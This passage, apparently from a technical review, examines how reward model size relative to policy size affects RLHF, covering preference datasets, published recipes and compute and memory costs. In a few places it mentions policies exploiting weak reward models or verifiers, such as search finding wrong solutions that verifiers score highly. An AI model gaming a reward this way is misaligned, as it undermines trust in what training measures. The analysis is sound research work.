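The larger model's advantage grew with the dataset, whereas it should have shrunk if size simply acted like a higher $p$. The datasets also differ in source and quality, so the number of pairs may not fully explain the growth. Still, the pattern agrees with the 2022 finding that larger reward models generally improved faster once they had enough comparisons. On a test of human preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, the 72B model's advantage grew only from 1.4 to 2.0 points.

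Training on the forum pairs first had a similar effect. With HelpSteer2, it raised the 72B model's average by 5.3 points, but the 7B model's by only 0.8. With the largest dataset, it raised both averages by a little over one point.

### Small reward models with better data

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after checking the labels. People verified a small share, and language models used those examples to judge similar pairs. In each round, the researchers looked for new pairs that resembled those the current reward model had got wrong, a practical version of the adaptive choice that the theory rules out.

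The reward models trained on the selected pairs had 0.6B to 8B parameters. The table shows average scores on seven static accuracy benchmarks for the models built on Qwen3.

| Reward model | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.6B | 70.9 |
| 1.7B | 75.2 |
| 4B | 77.8 |
| 8B | 79.3 |
| Best earlier 70B model | 73.8 |

The 1.7B model beat a model about forty times its size, though it scored lower on two of the seven benchmarks. Size clearly helped when the data stayed the same. The base model also mattered. An 8B reward model built on Llama 3.1 and trained on the same pairs scored 85.8, 6.5 points more than the 8B Qwen3 version.

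The quality of the pairs mattered more than their number. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the small starting dataset, while about 290,000 checked pairs let an 8B reward model outperform the best earlier 70B model. (Four times as many comparisons had also made Tülu's mixed-data reward models more accurate without producing better policies.) Reversing the labels of rejected pairs and adding them back improved the results further, so many of the original labels must have been consistently wrong. Unlike the random noise in the theory, consistent mistakes don't average out as data grows.

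A few hundred labels can determine how a reward model behaves on one type of prompt. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained 4B and 8B reward models on 186,000 user reactions to chatbot answers. Some users had complained when the chatbot rightly refused a dangerous request. Correcting 572 labels from such complaints raised the 4B model's accuracy at preferring proper refusals from 28.5% to 90.4%. But it also lowered the model's accuracy at preferring helpful answers when requests were harmless, from 97.0% to 72.0%, so the correction went somewhat too far.

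Peng and colleagues found that reward models were better when trained on feedback from ten times as many users, even with the same number of examples. The 8B model beat the 4B model on every benchmark. Even the 4B model was much better than earlier 70B models at picking a correct answer over a wrong one with a more appealing style (68.6% against at most 54.0%), though it did worse on the original RewardBench.

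All of these are gains in static accuracy, which, as Malik and colleagues found, need not lead to a better policy.

### Results from trained policies

*WorldPM* tests the effect of extra preference data at a fixed reward model size. Wang and colleagues trained a 32B policy once with each of two 72B reward models, one of which had first been trained on the forum pairs. That reward model produced a better policy on all five of the company's internal tests, by 1.1 points on open questions and up to 7.9 on code. More preference data therefore improved the policy even though the reward model was already more than twice its size.

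*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* varies both factors. Its reward models first learn to tell whether two answers came from the same language model, which requires no human labels. They then learn from human rankings. The table shows an 8B policy's average score on 20 benchmarks after PPO, with and without the first stage. Before PPO, its average was 56.5.

| Reward model training | 1.8B reward model | 7B reward model |
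|---|---|---|
| Human rankings only | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Both stages | 62.6 | 63.2 |

The extra stage improved the policy more than the larger reward model did, and the 1.8B reward model with both stages beat the 7B model with only one. All four reward models were given a reference answer when scoring, unlike ordinary reward models.

The same work includes a small test of relative size. Replacing the fully trained 1.8B reward model with the 7B one added about 0.6 points for a 7B Qwen2.5 policy and 1.9 points for a 32B one, which fits the idea that larger policies need larger reward models. But an 8B Llama policy gained 3.6 points, so differences between policy families may matter more than policy size. The two reward models had scored about the same on static preference tests, so those scores did not predict the gains.

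Liu and colleagues trained two policies with old and new Skywork reward models. The table gives averages over four chat benchmarks.

| Reward model | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Old, 8B | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Old, 27B | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| New, 4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| New, 8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |

For both policies, the new 4B reward model, about half the policy's size, did better than the old 27B one, which was more than three times the policy's size. Within each generation, the larger reward model did better.

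The comparison may overstate the value of the new data. Liu and colleagues took the training prompts from their own pool of preference data, which should suit the new reward models, since a mismatch between prompts and preference data had hurt RLHF in other experiments. The reward models also come from different families, so the differences within each generation may not be due to size alone. The largest reward model they report training on the new pairs had only 9B parameters, and a 27B model trained on the same pairs might have raised both policies' scores further.

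## What reward model sizes published recipes use, and what a larger one costs

Published RLHF recipes use reward models from about one-thirtieth to nine times the size of the policy. Developers chose these sizes for many reasons, including cost, stability and which models they already had, so common practice is weak evidence about which size works best. A reward model that outputs a single score takes less compute than its parameter count suggests, because it processes each finished response in one forward pass, while the policy has to generate responses token by token and then be trained on them.

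### Early recipes from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

InstructGPT used the same 6B reward model for all three of its policies, the largest of which was 175B. Ouyang and colleagues found that 175B reward models could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons but trained less stably. This made them less suitable for initializing PPO's value network, which predicts the reward. Making both networks that large would also have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. In preliminary experiments, 6B reward models trained reliably at many learning rates and "led to equally strong PPO models".

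If a 6B reward model was as good as a 175B one for the largest policy, that would count against the relative-size hypothesis. But the claim appears in only one sentence of an appendix, and short training could explain the similar performance. The final runs lasted about 500 PPO iterations with a KL penalty, and in the later OpenAI experiments, reward models of different sizes gave similar results early in training.

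In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic trained policies of seven sizes, from 13M to 52B parameters, each once with a 52B reward model and once with a reward model of the policy's own size. The researchers split the preference data in half, trained the policies against reward models trained on one half, and scored the results with reward models trained on the other.

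Policies trained against the smaller, matched reward models eventually scored poorly with the 52B evaluator. Matching the sizes is therefore not enough, since a 13M reward model is inaccurate even when its policy is also 13M. But the comparison probably favours the 52B reward model, because an evaluator of the same size is likely to make some of the same mistakes. Nearly all the preference data also came from 52B models, so the reward models had been trained on few responses like those of the small policies. Some runs also became unstable. Even the 52B reward models had limits, because after about 150,000 training samples, the score from the reward model used for training began to rise above the score from the one trained on the other half of the data.

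Meta kept the two models similar for a different reason. It started its reward models from checkpoints of the chat model so that they would have the policy's knowledge (*Llama 2*, 2023). A reward model without that knowledge may favour invented facts because it can't distinguish them from real ones. This suggests that a reward model should have at least as much knowledge as its policy, which usually means being at least as large.

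Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons. Larger reward models were more accurate for a similar amount of data, and their accuracy was still rising at the end of data collection. *Llama 2* concludes that a better reward model translates directly into a better chat model, all else being equal. Later results make this doubtful, since Tülu policies trained with 8B reward models were almost equally good even when the reward models' benchmark scores were very different.

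For most of the project, Meta trained its policies without PPO. The 70B policy generated several answers to each prompt, and Meta fine-tuned it on the answer that the best reward model available at the time scored highest. Meta fine-tuned the smaller policies on the 70B policy's selected answers too, so the reward model did not have to score the smaller policies' own answers at this stage.

### Recipes from 2025 and 2026

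NVIDIA has used some of the largest reward models relative to policy size. *Nemotron-Cascade* pairs a 72B reward model with 8B and 14B policies, because the larger model handled unfamiliar answers better and was less affected by style. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses a 235B judge for a 30B policy. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (22B for the judge and 3B for the policy). The judge reads two responses, describes their strengths and weaknesses, then scores both. NVIDIA chose this format because earlier work found that such judges generalize better than Bradley-Terry reward models and are harder to exploit. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same judge.

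Reward models may also gain more from increased size if they are generative, meaning they write out their judgments instead of only giving a score. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) finds that score-only models have higher static accuracy at 7B to 8B but improve little even at 70B, while generative ones improve substantially from 7B to 32B. The small gains for score-only models can't be a general rule, because such models improved steadily with size in NVIDIA's own tests.

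Choosing the larger of two generative judges can also produce a worse policy. In *R-Align* (2026), an 8B policy kept improving when its judge was Qwen3-14B, but got worse when its judge was RRM-32B. The judges' scores had differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. But the judges were trained differently, so the result may have had nothing to do with their size.

*Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes how the e-commerce company Shopee used an 8B judge to train CompassMax-V3-Thinking, a mixture-of-experts policy on the scale of a hundred billion parameters. Shopee chose the judge's base model for its reasoning ability. When a reference answer was available, the judge only had to decide whether the policy's answer was at least as good, which is easier than scoring an answer without one.

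Other recipes use a judge the same size as the policy. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), a 30B judge raised a 30B policy's score on the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2 from 41% to 69%. The policy had received only a little supervised fine-tuning, so it had plenty of room to improve. A judge of the same size trained only to give correct verdicts, and not sound reasons for them, led to a creative-writing score about 7 points lower.

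According to the technical commentary *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek has the DeepSeek-V4 policy judge its own answers on tasks that are hard to check automatically, and training improves its writing and judging together. The larger version of the model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token, according to the online summary *DeepSeek V4*.

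A policy that judges its own answers has the same knowledge in both roles, which addresses Meta's concern about reward models that lack knowledge the policy has. Its judgement may also improve as its answers do. But it is likely to have the same blind spots in both roles, so it could give a high reward to a wrong answer that it judges to be correct.

| Policy | Policy size | Reward model size | Ratio | Main argument for the choice |
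|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 1.3B, 6B, 175B | 6B | 4.6, 1, 0.03 | Stable training, lower cost |
| Anthropic's largest assistant | 52B | 52B | 1 | Larger reward models are more robust |
| Llama 2-Chat | 7B to 70B | Best available at the time | Varied | Shares the policy's knowledge |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 8B, 14B | 72B | 9, 5.1 | Copes with unfamiliar answers, less swayed by style |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30B (3B active) | 235B (22B active) | 7.8 | Generalizes better, harder to exploit |
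| CompassMax-V3-Thinking | Hundred-billion scale | 8B | Below about 0.1 | Reasoning ability |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T (49B active) | The policy itself | 1 | Trains writing and judging together |

The availability of larger models probably explains much of this pattern. A developer with an 8B policy can download a 72B model and turn it into a reward model. Matching that ratio for a 1.6T policy would take a model with more than 14 trillion parameters, which no developer could easily find. The largest policies may therefore have relatively small reward models even if larger ones would help.

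These sizes also apply only to the part of training that needs a learned reward. For mathematics, *Nemotron-Cascade* uses a program that compares the final answer with the correct one, and for programming it runs the code. Such checks take little compute compared with a large reward model, but they can miss important aspects of quality. For example, a program that only checks whether a summary has fewer than 300 words would give full marks to a terrible short summary. For instructions like this, *Nemotron-Cascade* combined the check with the 72B reward model's score when training its dedicated reasoning models. An answer that broke the rule earned 0, and any other answer earned 1 plus the reward model's score, which was rescaled to between 0 and 1.

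### Is judging easier than writing?

A small reward model could be enough for a large policy if recognizing a good answer takes less ability than writing one. In mathematics, a single early mistake can ruin a solution, and a model that writes one token at a time can't go back to correct it. A reward model scores the finished solution, so it only has to detect that the solution contains an error.

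*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021), from OpenAI, tested this idea on grade-school mathematics problems. A model called the generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a second model, the verifier, learned to predict whether each solution's final answer was correct. On test problems, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the verifier chose one. With enough training problems, adding a verifier helped about as much as making the generator 30 times larger.

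Cobbe and colleagues then varied the generator and verifier sizes separately. A large generator with a small verifier did significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier, and verifiers much smaller than their generators were still very effective. The researchers suggest that verifiers may often rely on fairly crude clues instead of checking each solution thoroughly.

This finding is better evidence about how to divide a fixed number of parameters than about whether large generators need large verifiers. A large generator solves more problems even without a verifier, so it can reach a higher final score while gaining less from verification. Similarly, when the 2026 creative-writing experiments used answer-only judges, an 8B policy with a 4B judge beat a 4B policy with an 8B judge.

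The test also used the verifier to select among samples, not for RLHF. The generator was not trained on the verifier's scores, so it could not adapt its solutions to the crude clues the verifier relied on. Even with selection alone, accuracy with a 6B verifier rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell, as the search began to find wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Choosing among 400 samples corresponds to a KL distance of only 5 nats, and PPO usually moves a policy much further.

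*FLARE* (2026) makes a related argument for using a 4B-parameter model to judge coding agents, which are language models that fix software over many steps. The judge doesn't need to solve the whole problem, because the agent finds and carries out the repair while the judge only diagnoses a completed step, using the available evidence and a fixed list of error types. This argument is most convincing when the judge's task is this narrow.

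Judging also gets harder as answers become more alike. The helpfulness reward model in *Llama 2* agreed with the labellers on 80.7% of pairs where they rated one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% where they rated the difference negligible or were unsure. Part of this drop comes from disagreement among the labellers. Anthropic's reward models were also less accurate when both responses had high scores. Anthropic suggests that telling sophisticated answers apart may require greater ability, though the training data also contained fewer such pairs. A reward model that is good enough at the start of training may therefore be too weak for the answers the policy writes later.

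For questions of fact, judging an answer may be no easier than writing one. One of Anthropic's test pairs contained two answers to a question about US presidential elections. One admitted not knowing, and the other confidently described the system but gave the number of electors as 270 instead of 538. The reward models scored the wrong answer much higher. People wrote both answers, so they were unlike the reward models' training data, but a judge can catch this mistake only if it has learned the correct number or can look it up.

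### Operations per generated token

The cost of a larger reward model is easiest to estimate by counting arithmetic operations. Running a network with $N$ parameters over one token takes about $2N$ operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about $4N$ more. If the policy has $P$ parameters and the reward model $R$, each token under GRPO requires roughly:

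- $2P$ for the policy to generate it
- $2P$ for the reference model to process it, which the KL penalty requires
- $6P$ to update the policy
- $2R$ for the reward model to read it

The total is

$$C = 10P + 2R = 10P\left(1 + \frac{R}{5P}\right)$$

so the relative increase depends only on the ratio of the two sizes. A matched reward model adds 20% at any scale, and a reward model has to be five times the policy's size to double the cost.

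| Policy | Reward model | Operations per token (billions) | Increase due to the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None (automatic check) | 80 | – |
| 8B | 8B | 96 | 20% |
| 8B | 70B | 220 | 175% |
| 175B | 6B | 1,762 | 0.7% |
| 175B | 175B | 2,100 | 20% |

Replacing an 8B reward model with a 70B one therefore makes training an 8B policy about 2.3 times as expensive, even though the reward model is nearly nine times as large.

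Sampling more responses isn't necessarily a better use of compute than using a larger reward model. In the GLM experiments, a 9B policy trained with GRPO scored slightly higher with a 32B reward model and 4 responses per prompt than with a 9B reward model and 16. By the formula, the first setup takes only 36% as many operations as the second, assuming responses of equal length. The difference in scores could be due to chance.

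The formula can overstate the cost for policies that reason before answering. *Nemotron-Cascade* has no KL penalty, which removes the reference pass, and its reward model reads only the final answer. If the final answer makes up a fraction $f$ of the tokens, the cost per token becomes

$$C = 8P + 2fR$$

If $f$ is one-tenth, an 8B policy requires 65.6 billion operations with an 8B reward model and 78.4 billion with a 72B one, an increase of only about 20%.

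Training the reward model takes additional compute. The 72B model in *Nemotron-Cascade* was trained on 82,000 pairs, or 164,000 responses, at about $6R$ operations per token. During RLHF it then scored about 820,000 responses at $2R$ per token. If the responses were similar in length, training the reward model took about 60% as many operations as using it. A developer can spread the training compute over several policies by reusing the reward model, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT.

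### Value networks and judges that write

PPO is more expensive than GRPO because its value network has to learn during training. A value network with $V$ parameters needs about $2V$ operations to predict the reward at each token and $6V$ for its updates. This gives a total of

$$C = 10P + 2R + 8V$$

In InstructGPT, the value network was the same size as the reward model, so each additional reward model parameter added ten operations per token, compared with two when there is no value network. For the 175B policy, the total is about 1,810 billion operations per token with 6B reward and value networks and 3,500 billion with 175B ones. A 175B reward model would therefore have nearly doubled the compute for PPO, compared with an increase of about 19% under GRPO, which has no value network. This makes Ouyang and colleagues' choice of a 6B reward model easier to understand, but compute is a weaker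 reason to keep the reward model small for developers who no longer use a value network.

A judge that writes out its reasoning generates tokens for every verdict, and the number of verdicts can grow quickly with the number of responses compared. *Nemotron 3 Nano* samples 16 responses per prompt, which form 120 possible pairs. To save compute, NVIDIA arranges the responses in a circle and compares each one only with the next, which takes 16 comparisons. Each response is shown first in one comparison and second in another, so the judge's position bias tends to cancel out.

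The following estimate uses that recipe's active parameter counts, 3B for the policy and 22B for the judge, with invented token counts. Each response has 4,000 tokens, including a 500-token final answer, and the judge writes 1,000 tokens per comparison.

| Task | Trillions of operations per response |
|---|---|
| Generating the response and training the policy on it | 120 |
| Scoring the final answer with a score-only model of the judge's size | 22 |
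| Judging in a circle (16 comparisons per prompt) | 88 |
| Judging every pair (120 comparisons per prompt) | 660 |

Judging with the circle takes somewhat less compute than training the policy, while judging every pair takes more than five times as much. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* nevertheless compares all pairs to give the policy a more reliable signal.

The extra expense doesn't guarantee a better policy, since the answer-only judges of Raychev and colleagues usually trained better policies than their thinking judges.

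### Memory and elapsed time

A large reward model can be hard to use even when there is enough compute to run it, because its parameters have to fit in memory. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, an 8B reward model needs 16 GB and a 70B one needs 140 GB, which is more than many single accelerators can hold. The policy needs much more memory per parameter because training also stores gradients and optimizer state. A common setup uses 16 bytes per parameter, so an 8B policy takes up 128 GB, and its frozen reference model adds 16 GB.

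Together, these networks need about 160 GB with an 8B reward model and 284 GB with a 70B one, not counting the memory used to process text. PPO with an 8B value network would add 128 GB, nearly as much as a 70B reward model. Mixture-of-experts judges reduce computation but not memory. NVIDIA's 235B judge does about as much arithmetic per token as a 22B model, but its weights still take up 470 GB at 16 bits. A policy that judges itself needs no second set of weights.

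Developers can also save memory by loading frozen models only when they are needed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a later training stage in which one model learns to match the outputs of more than ten specialist teacher models. DeepSeek keeps the teachers' weights in shared storage until they are needed. It also stores many of the weights in 4 bits during generation, which reduces memory use and the time spent moving data. The same methods could make a large reward model more practical, although loading it repeatedly takes time.

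Operation counts are a poor guide to elapsed time, mainly because generation is slow. A policy generates a response one token at a time and must read its weights from memory for each token. For an 8B policy with 16 GB of weights, an accelerator that reads 3 TB per second needs about 5.3 milliseconds per token, or 21 seconds for a 4,000-token response, even if the arithmetic takes almost no time. The accelerator can generate many responses at once, but the batch may have to wait for the longest one.

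A score-only reward model processes all the tokens of a finished response together, which uses the hardware much more efficiently than generating tokens one at a time. Its share of the elapsed time can therefore be smaller than its share of the operations. A judge that writes out its reasoning loses this advantage and can become a second bottleneck. A judge on separate machines can score finished responses while the policy is still writing others, but those machines may sit idle for the rest of each training step.

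Generation speed depends heavily on the software setup. Meta spread the weights of its 70B policy across many accelerators to fit them in memory, which made generation about 20 times slower. Gathering a full copy of the weights on each machine before generation removed much of the delay. Each PPO iteration took about 330 seconds on average, so a run of 200 to 400 iterations took between 18 and 37 hours.
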